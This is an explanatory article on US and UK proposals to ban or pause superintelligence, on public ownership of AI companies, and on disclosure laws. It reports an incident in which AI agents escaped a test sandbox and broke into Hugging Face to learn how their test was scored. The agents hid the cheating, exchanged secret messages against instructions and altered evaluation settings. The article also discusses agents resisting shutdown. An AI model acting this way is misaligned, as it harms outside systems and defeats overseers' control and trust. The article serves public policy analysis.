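# Proposals to pause AI, take it into public ownership and require disclosure: the arguments for and against

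## What the proposals are and where they stand

Most laws on artificial intelligence let companies build it but set rules for testing it, selling it and paying for the harm it does. Some legislators want to go further. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they have introduced bills that would stop some or all AI development. One bill in the US Senate would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. Lawmakers in California, Congress and the European Union have passed or proposed requirements for companies to disclose what material went into a model or where they use AI.

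Two of the bills to halt AI development target superintelligence, a term for AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks, though each bill defines it differently. A third would halt construction of the data centers that AI runs in. Some of these halts are moratoriums, which, unlike bans, end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The American superintelligence bill would ban superintelligence and also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

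Public ownership allows AI development to continue but changes who collects the profits and, where the shares carry votes, who helps make decisions. A legislature can require companies to hand over shares, a government can negotiate for them, or a public body can build and run its own AI systems.

Disclosure laws require companies to share information that only they hold, without restricting what they build or changing who owns them. For example, a novelist learns whether a developer trained on her books, a customer learns that the "agent" in the chat window is a machine, and a labor department learns how many layoffs employers attribute to AI.

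Real bills mix these aims. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would halt data center construction until Congress had, among other things, made sure that AI companies share their wealth with the public. During the halt, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center.

### How a frontier model is made, and where a law can take hold

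Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a very long list of numbers called parameters and a recipe for combining them. The parameters start out random. During training, software gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right answer more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text and code, and often images and sound. Developers then train the network further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

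The amount of calculation follows a rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each fragment of text:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments

Meta trained Llama 3.1, a large 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments of text, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers use this total when they set compute thresholds. California's law on frontier developers, for example, starts at 10²⁶ operations. Running the finished model takes much less computation per fragment, about two operations for each parameter, but a popular service also needs data centers because it answers millions of people at once.

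Large AI training runs are hard to hide. Each uses tens of thousands of chips, which only a few companies make, and the buildings that house them draw as much power as a town. Finding a building and reading its electricity meter is much easier than judging what a piece of software may be able to do next year, so computing power is the natural point of control for a halt. This control is weaker once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can then download and run the "open-weight" model, and no regulator can recall the copies.

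A developer has to gather and copy its training data before training begins, so it can know what it used. Outsiders cannot reliably work this out from the finished parameters, because a model does not store a list of its sources. A legal duty on the developer to disclose the data is therefore close to the only way to get a full account of it.

Shares are a point of control because building frontier models takes enormous sums, and companies raise much of the money by selling ownership. Companies already keep legal records of who owns their shares, so a legislature can change ownership without taking over any hardware. Suppose a company has 100 shares and a statute requires it to issue 100 new ones to a public fund. The public now owns half the company, and the stake of an investor with 10 shares falls from 10 percent to 5 percent. This is called dilution, and much of the legal argument over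 public ownership is about whether it amounts to seizing property.

### From an open letter to draft laws

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

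The institute's second appeal, in October 2025, was much shorter and asked for more. Its signatories, who included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. This "prohibition" is a moratorium in the sense used here because it has conditions for ending, though they might never be met. The 2023 letter set its threshold by an existing model, so a laboratory could tell roughly which training runs it covered. The 2025 statement, by contrast, concerns a kind of system that the signatories hoped nobody would build, and they did not say who would decide when scientists had reached consensus. A law based on the statement would have to define superintelligence and specify who makes that decision.

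In December 2025 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal. The House of Lords discussed an international moratorium the following month. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), a website's copy of the official record, one speaker recalled the British committee that proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos well before the science made such a rule necessary. In March 2026 Sanders introduced his data center bill. Its findings, the opening passage that gives the reasons for the bill, quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

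The two superintelligence bills followed in September. Sobel presented his on September 8. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government declined, although Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, noted that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the American bill on September 23.

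The subject has since become more prominent in British politics. On the morning of November 19, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) previewed the first debate on the matter in the Commons chamber. Eleven days later, Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries should unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Many opponents of a ban could also accept that principle.

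### The other "AI moratorium", and the other kind of disclosure

A great deal of the 2025 news about an "AI moratorium" concerns a proposed pause on state regulation, which would have left companies free to build AI as before. In May of that year, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the clause. In December, President Donald Trump pursued the same aim with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a draft federal law to override them, which lawyers call preemption. Preemption matters to the disclosure laws in particular because several of the American ones in force come from California, and a broad enough federal statute could cancel them.

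"Transparency" has a similar double meaning. The disclosure measures covered here concern training data and the use of AI, while other transparency laws concern safety. California in September 2025 and New York that December enacted laws requiring large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer could comply fully with these laws without naming any book it had trained on, and a regulator would learn little from a complete list of training material about whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

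### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

When a member of Congress introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to a committee. Most bills go no further, because the committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing and a vote. A bill that leaves committee needs a majority on the floor, and in the Senate 60 of the 100 senators must usually vote to end debate first. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

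The superintelligence bill had poor prospects at each of these steps. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Roll Call reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Any bill that has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsor has to introduce a new one. The federal bills in the table below therefore have about four weeks left.

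In Britain the obstacle is a lack of debating time. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and normally commands a majority. Parallel Parliament's *Presentation Bills (PMBs) currently before Parliament* notes that every government bill since 1986 has passed second reading, the first debate and vote on a bill's principle. Private members' bills, which come from MPs who are not ministers, take priority on only 13 Fridays in the current session, under a Commons order reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). The best places on those days go to 20 MPs who win a ballot. Sobel instead used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but gives the bill no time for debate.

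Bills further down the list come up at the end of the day, when no time remains for debate, and can pass only if nobody calls "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records a series of bills put off this way, including one on safety in multi-storey car parks. A bill with the same title was again awaiting its second reading sixteen months later, on November 13, 2026, the date first set for Sobel's bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for that day, 13 of them from the MP for Christchurch, but not Sobel's. Seven of the session's 13 Fridays remain, all between January and March 2027. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* gives lack of time and lack of government support as the reasons such bills rarely succeed. Without that support, the realistic use of Sobel's bill is to put pressure on ministers.

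The disclosure measures vary more in status, and some have been law for years. The table's entries for the smaller federal bills rely on the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in February 2026.

| Measure | Date and sponsor | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | September 2026; Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Bans superintelligence; pauses advanced AI until a new department sets rules | Unveiled September 23, then still without a number |
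| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | September 2026; Alex Sobel MP | Bans developing, deploying and operating superintelligence | Awaiting second reading; absent from the November 13 list |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214 (US) | March 2026; Sanders, with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Halts building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress enacts safeguards | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
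| Moratorium on state AI laws (US) | May 2025; House Republicans, in a budget bill | Bars states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Struck out by the Senate, July 2025 |
| S. 4825 (US) | 2026; Senate bill | Gives the public half of the largest AI companies | Introduced |
| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385 (US) | 2025; Rep. Jay Obernolte | Sets up a national AI research resource | Introduced, as of February 2026 |
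| TRAIN Act, H.R. 7209 / S. 2455 (US) | 2025–26; Rep. Madeleine Dean, Sen. Peter Welch | Lets copyright owners use subpoenas to learn whether a developer trained on their work | Introduced, as of February 2026 |
| CLEAR Act, S. 3813 (US) | 2026; Sen. Adam Schiff | Makes companies notify the Register of Copyrights of copyrighted training material | Introduced, as of February 2026 |
| AB 2013 (California) | 2024; Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin | Makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data | In force since January 2026 |
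| AI Act (EU) | 2024; proposed by the European Commission | Requires a public summary of training content, and notice to people dealing with AI | In force since August 2024; duties begin in stages |
| SB 1001 (California) | 2018; Sen. Robert Hertzberg | Forbids passing off a bot as a person to sell goods or sway votes | In force since July 2019 |
| SB 942 (California) | 2024; Sen. Josh Becker | Makes large providers mark AI-generated media and offer a detection tool | Enacted; start date later moved to August 2026 |
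| SB 243 (California) | 2025; Sen. Steve Padilla | Makes companion chatbots disclose that they are AI where users could be misled | In force since January 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108 (US) | 2025; Sens. Josh Hawley, Mark Warner | Makes major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs | Introduced, as of February 2026 |

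## The United States bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. The announcement named no other sponsors and came with a one-page summary but no bill text, which followed on September 23. The Senate has since numbered the bill S. 5493, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticizes that version from a libertarian standpoint. Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself.

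### What it would ban and what it would pause

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, but the definition changed between the sponsors' September summary and the bill text three weeks later. The summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

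Another, much broader clause forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. According to Reason, they include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also reports the capacity to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Deployment includes internal use, so a company could not keep such a system for its own engineers. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, but Casar presented the list to reporters as part of the ban.

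The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That threshold is low for 2026, since Llama 3.1 passed it in 2024 and California's threshold is ten times as high. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

Neither condition has a deadline, so the length of the pause would depend more on politics than on any finding about safety. The president would nominate the department's secretary, the Senate would vote on the nominee, and Congress would have to pay for the staff. A president who disliked AI could stretch the pause over years by leaving posts empty, while one who liked it could fill them quickly and issue lenient rules.

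Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. A board of experts would advise the department but not make the decisions.

The department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Operators can destroy a model by deleting every copy of its parameters, provided they know where all the copies are. Removing a single capability is much harder, because a skill does not usually sit in one part of the network. Developers more often train a model to refuse certain requests, but someone who holds the parameters can often undo this with a little more training. Some dangerous skills are also useful, such as finding security holes, which helps both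 intruders and the engineers who repair the holes.

A company that breaks or tries to get around the ban or the pause would face forced dissolution, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know of a serious risk and go ahead anyway. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so an engineer who never meant to build a hacking system could be guilty if she knew that the next training run might well produce one. If the law punished only intentional violations, though, a company could keep training more capable models and argue that it had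 not aimed at the forbidden result.

### Whether today's strongest models would already be illegal

The main definition of superintelligence is hard to apply because it does not specify which humans a system has to beat. An ordinary adult, a working professional and the best specialist in the world set very different standards. The strongest models of late 2026 outdo an ordinary adult at most tasks that a person can do at a keyboard, in far more subjects than anyone has time to study, so they may already be superintelligent by that standard. They are not superintelligent when compared with the leading specialists, because they do not yet beat them at most of their work.

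The word "match" in the summary's definition also matters, because it counts AI that equals people as superintelligence, while the later text requires a system to do better than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI that equals people across most intellectual tasks. If Brockman was right, Astra would already be illegal under the summary's definition, but not necessarily under the later text.

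The summary's wording about easy modification widens the definition further. A model often performs much better without new training when engineers give it better tools, let it work for longer or run many copies as a team. A regulator would have to judge each model by the best system that its developer or anyone else could readily build around it.

When they published the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor characteristics. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories use now.

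There is independent evidence for the research trait. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that progress by Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that the bill also covers automating research, without that qualifier.

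Read literally, the bill would make it illegal to build, sell or keep the strongest current models, whether or not they count as superintelligence. It might also apply to much weaker models, since one that can bluff at poker or write a convincing scam letter has some capacity to deceive. Because the clause covers possession, a student with an open-weight model on her laptop could be breaking the law.

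The sponsors probably intend a milder rule, under which a company may keep a model once it has removed the dangerous capabilities. They want the new department to supervise that removal, which would make no sense if the company had to give up the model anyway. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about "medical breakthroughs". But AI research consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, and nobody has a dependable way to remove a model's ability to do AI research without damaging its other programming skills, so a company that complied would be selling a much weaker product.

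In an interview released on November 11, Casar turned to a narrower idea, a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. He thought some Republicans might support it. He cited the current bill as the model for such a ban, but that bill uses the term only once and does not define it. A new bill would need a definition that separates self-improvement from the everyday use of AI coding tools at AI companies, which has helped speed up progress at Anthropic.

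### The loss-of-control argument

The sponsors' central claim is that people could lose control of AI more capable than themselves. Their statements skip some of the steps. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies may soon build systems that exceed human ability at most intellectual tasks.
2. Nobody can yet make sure that such a system will do only what its developers intend.
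3. A system that pursued some other aim, and outmatched the people supervising it, could defeat their attempts to stop it.
4. The damage could be immense and permanent, so developers could not learn from the first failure.
5. Companies will not stop of their own accord.

If all five are true, somebody has to stop the companies before they build the system, and only governments can do that.

People in the industry mostly disagree about when such systems will arrive, not whether they are possible. METR's estimate for Anthropic and Brockman's remark about Astra both suggest that the question is urgent.

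Sanders and Casar cite an incident from July 2026 as evidence that developers lack control. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which its models worked as agents, programs that can take a series of actions on a computer by themselves. They were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but two models got out of the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Sanders and Casar put the number of agents at over 1,000 and said they had exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office). Both counts can be right, because a company can run hundreds of copies of one model at the same time.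 OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Axios reported that the agents broke in to find answers to their assignment, tried to hide the cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answer keys.

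The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose track of its own systems. OpenAI had not asked for any of this, and its monitoring missed a very large number of agents acting together. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office noted that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged cases in which their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could permanently defeat human control. The agents were pursuing a test score, and people were able to investigate afterwards and publish what had happened. The sponsors' release quotes three of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", but three messages picked from tens of thousands do not show how common such messages were, and a model's messages are not always a reliable guide to why it acted.

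Supporters of a ban can reply that a narrow aim is exactly what worries them. An agent can break into a company without malice, simply because the break-in helps with its task. Avoiding shutdown would also help with almost any task, because an agent can't finish a task after someone turns it off. The July agents broke in and hid the evidence because doing so helped with their task. Researchers don't yet know how reliably more capable models would resist shutdown for the same reason, but they can test it.

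The argument for the ban depends mostly on the claim that developers would get no second chance. If abilities grow gradually, failures like July's come early, do limited damage and show engineers what to fix, much as air crashes have made flying safer. If AI takes over AI research and abilities jump within months, the first serious failure could come from a system that nobody can stop. Recursive self-improvement matters so much to the argument because it is the most plausible way to get such a jump. Sanders's own comparisons, to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic, do not show that there would be no second chance. The world recovered from Chernobyl and responded with stricter rules for reactors, and most countries with nuclear power kept it. A permanent ban is justified only if the possible harm is worse than that, or if other means are very unlikely to prevent it.

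His office also warns that AI has recently helped create new viruses and could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions. This danger is serious, but it comes from people who misuse AI, and a perfectly obedient model would make it worse. The danger is therefore a stronger reason to strictly control who can use certain abilities than to accept the loss-of-control argument.

The sponsors quote AI companies' promises to stop by themselves. Meta said last year that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if they could no longer operate their systems safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The promises are hard to enforce because each company decides when it has reached the limit, and it can hold back one model while it trains the next.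 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the time of the announcement that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reported. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to those that carry on, which is a good reason to prefer a law that binds all of them.

### The case against a ban

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a profound mistake" in the think tank's response. He argued that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He considers these benefits already tangible and many of the worst risks still speculative, so he thinks safety research and testing should continue alongside development. He also expects China to continue development regardless, an objection that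 applies to any pause by a single country.

Castro did not estimate the benefits that a ban would forgo, which depend heavily on the part of the bill in question. The pause would spare many specialized scientific systems, since a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, needs far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But scientists and programmers already use general-purpose models for a wide range of work, and applying the precursor list literally would take away the best of them. Patients would also lose whatever future systems might have discovered. Nobody can measure that loss in advance, but it could be very large.

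This drawback is harder to defend because the ban is permanent. The October 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition, but Sanders and Casar's ban has none. If researchers solved the control problem in ten years, superintelligence would remain illegal until Congress passed another law. Supporters may see this as an advantage, because lifting the ban would require a public vote in Congress, whereas an agency could lift a conditional ban under industry pressure.

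Castro's preference for testing alongside development is sound if dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests detect them in time. The July break-in happened during a test, which shows that testing can bring out dangerous behavior and can itself cause harm. Testing is a poor safeguard if a model is already dangerous while its developer is still examining it.

Other critics worry about the department itself. Reason mocks the idea that saving humanity should require a new cabinet department. A more substantial concern is that the same officials would approve plans, grant charters, inspect systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of some of them. A president could use these powers to favor friendly companies or punish hostile ones, and large companies could afford the lawyers and paperwork for a charter more easily than small ones. Casar replies that voluntary commitments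 based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". American regulators do approve new drugs and nuclear reactors before anyone may use them. But a drug regulator tests a specific product against a specific disease, and it has decades of experience of what a good trial looks like. The new department would have to judge a general-purpose system before development had even begun, with no established method for doing so.

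Some groups that share the sponsors' fears have not endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". His organization had already backed a narrower bill.

### What narrower laws would have done in July

That bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. It would generally apply to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to stop a model, cut off users, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the whole system down. In an emergency, the Department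 of Homeland Security could order them to use these means, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Depending on the threat, the order could range from limiting access or throttling a model's capabilities to a complete shutdown.

Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve the evidence, including the model's parameters. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so even the lower penalty would be ruinous. A company with a hundred times that revenue, about $137 million a day, could pay the higher penalty for some time if it thought a shutdown would cost it more.

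The bill would have done little during the July break-in. OpenAI's main problem was that it did not know it needed an off switch, and nobody can order a shutdown or report an incident before noticing it. The bill would have helped mainly afterwards, when Homeland Security could have suspended the models and investigators would have had a legal right to complete records. The incident also shows that engineers would have to protect the off switch from the agents, because a shutdown system on machines that agents can reach may not work when it is needed. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19 and changed evaluation settings.

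Senators are negotiating a different approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report on talks between the Republican majority leader, John Thune, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

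A power to block releases would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents escaped during a test inside OpenAI. The duty of care might have helped if it covered testing as well as finished products, since a careful developer would isolate its agents better and watch them more closely. Even then, the break-in probably would not count as a catastrophic risk, since Cruz has described the talks as being about biological and nuclear threats. If the override canceled the incident-reporting laws of California and New York without a federal equivalent, no one would have to report the next case, and the authorities could know less than they do now.

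Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the day Sanders announced the ban. Common Dreams reported that under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish guidelines for organizations that deploy AI agents. These could have included instructions for isolating a test properly, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore them.

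Of these proposals, only the superintelligence ban would probably have prevented the incident outright, had it come into force early enough. It would have barred OpenAI from possessing models with that hacking ability, even for internal use. But the same rule creates a problem for safety testing, because a developer usually has to train and run a model, and therefore possess it, to find out whether it has a forbidden trait. To be workable, the bill would need to let developers test for dangerous abilities under supervision and give them time to remove any they find or delete the model. Otherwise, a test that revealed a forbidden trait would be evidence of a crime, and companies would have a strong incentive to test less.

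### Asking a court for a halt

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The lawsuit does not need Congress to act. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

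The nonprofits have to persuade a court, which may be easier than winning over both chambers of Congress and a president who opposes strict regulation. But a court order would bind only the companies in the case, so a new competitor could carry on. The judge would also have to decide from evidence which models are too dangerous to develop, whereas Sanders and Casar settle this by definition. A chief executive's statement that AI might threaten humanity helps show that the company knew of a risk, but not that its next model would cause the harm. The nonprofits would also lose the legal basis for their claim if the Senate negotiations led Congress to override state AI laws in terms broad enough to cover general business laws applied to AI development.

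## The United Kingdom bill to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence in Britain. It defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do to the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. It would also restrict three things that could lead to such a system: computing power, certain dangerous skills and the automation of AI research. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the text with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

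ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses. Press quotations from the version Sobel presented on September 8 match it almost exactly. Out-Law has "capability" in the definition where the draft has "capabilities", and the prohibition Stan quotes follows the draft's opening words. MPs often present such bills with only a title and publish the text shortly before second reading, so other clauses could differ.

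### Defining superintelligence by the threat to the state

Under clause 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously harm national security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" four human authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft leaves open whether a system must be able to do this to all four or only one.

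This definition avoids the main difficulty with the American one, which does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. A program that was better at mathematics than every living mathematician would be legal in Britain if it posed no threat to the state. The definition also ignores a system's goals, so a system with the power to defeat the army would be illegal even if researchers proved that it would always obey its operators.

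However, clause 3 does not require the system to act on its own. Clause 2 counts as AI any system that adapts its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify, which could include a swarm of military drones. If the swarm could overwhelm British troops, it might legally count as a superintelligence even though it could not hold a conversation. The bill binds the Crown, meaning the government and its agencies, so this would also apply to the army's own drones. Adding the word "independently", which the draft uses elsewhere, would fix most of the problem.

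The problem of proof is harder to fix, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the police and the army by letting it try. Prosecutors would have to infer this ability from tests of narrower ones, and by then the system would already exist. ControlAI's solution is to regulate the steps that come before superintelligence, which the draft calls precursors.

### The three precursors

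The first precursor is resources, which the bill would only monitor. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as a resource and could add others. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much computing power each one uses and, as far as they know, what for. They would also have to file regular returns and report any customer they suspected of breaking the law. Unlike the American pause, the bill sets no limit on compute. A register would not go out of date, as a fixed limit does when developers learn to do more with less computation. But a supplier usually can't see what a customer is training, only how many chips it is using.

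Skills face tighter rules. The Home Secretary would have to list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing or acquiring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. The manipulation clause also requires serious harm and excludes protected free expression, so it would not cover a model that bluffs at poker, though the American bill might. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data and not rewarding the behavior during training. The bill does not forbid owning or selling a model that already has them.

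The draft's third category is accelerants, which it defines as goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if developers reached them. The only one so far is automated AI research, which the bill would ban outright. The ban covers work to let AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", which means that a system decides or materially influences the goals, designs or methods, and no person specified or approved them before each important stage.

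All three parts depend on regulations. A skill legally counts as a precursor only once the Home Secretary has listed it, and the draft sets no deadline for listing. A government that disliked the law could therefore keep much of it from taking effect for some time after Parliament passed it.

### Offenses and penalties

The most serious offense is intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The draft defines facilitating to include automated AI research and work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so an engineer could commit the offense without thinking about superintelligence.

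She could not defend herself by showing that she meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or did the work as part of research for another purpose. Almost every developer hopes to help medicine or the economy, so a defense of good intentions would excuse almost everyone.

Clause 7 also covers recklessness. Prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill. It must also take account of extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but a laboratory would get no credit for measures to manage the danger afterwards, such as guarding a finished system.

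Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A startup with a turnover of £5 million could therefore be fined more than three times its annual turnover. After a conviction, the court would also have to order the destruction of the models, data, code and hardware involved, unless investigators need them.

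Employees who are partly responsible for a company's offense would also be guilty of it, unless they could show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing, but this requirement would help a junior engineer only after she had been convicted.

### A coding company under the bill

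Once the Home Secretary has made all the regulations, a London company could legally train a model to write software if it took the required precautions. These would probably be demanding, because clause 13 requires rules for abilities that carry over into precursor skills, as programming does into hacking. A company that ignored the rules would commit an offense under clause 13(9). Clause 20 is supposed to set the fine but cites clause 13(7) by mistake, which Parliament would need to correct.

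Tests then show that the new model can break into networks that defeated its predecessor. The court would now presume a substantial risk, and the test results would count as a warning. The company would not be guilty yet, and a self-reporting scheme could protect it if it had taken the required measures, stopped training and told the authorities. If it carried on training in the same way, it could be reckless under clause 7(1)(b), and each further day would count as another offense. The American bill, read literally, gives a developer much less reason to look for dangerous abilities than the UK bill does.

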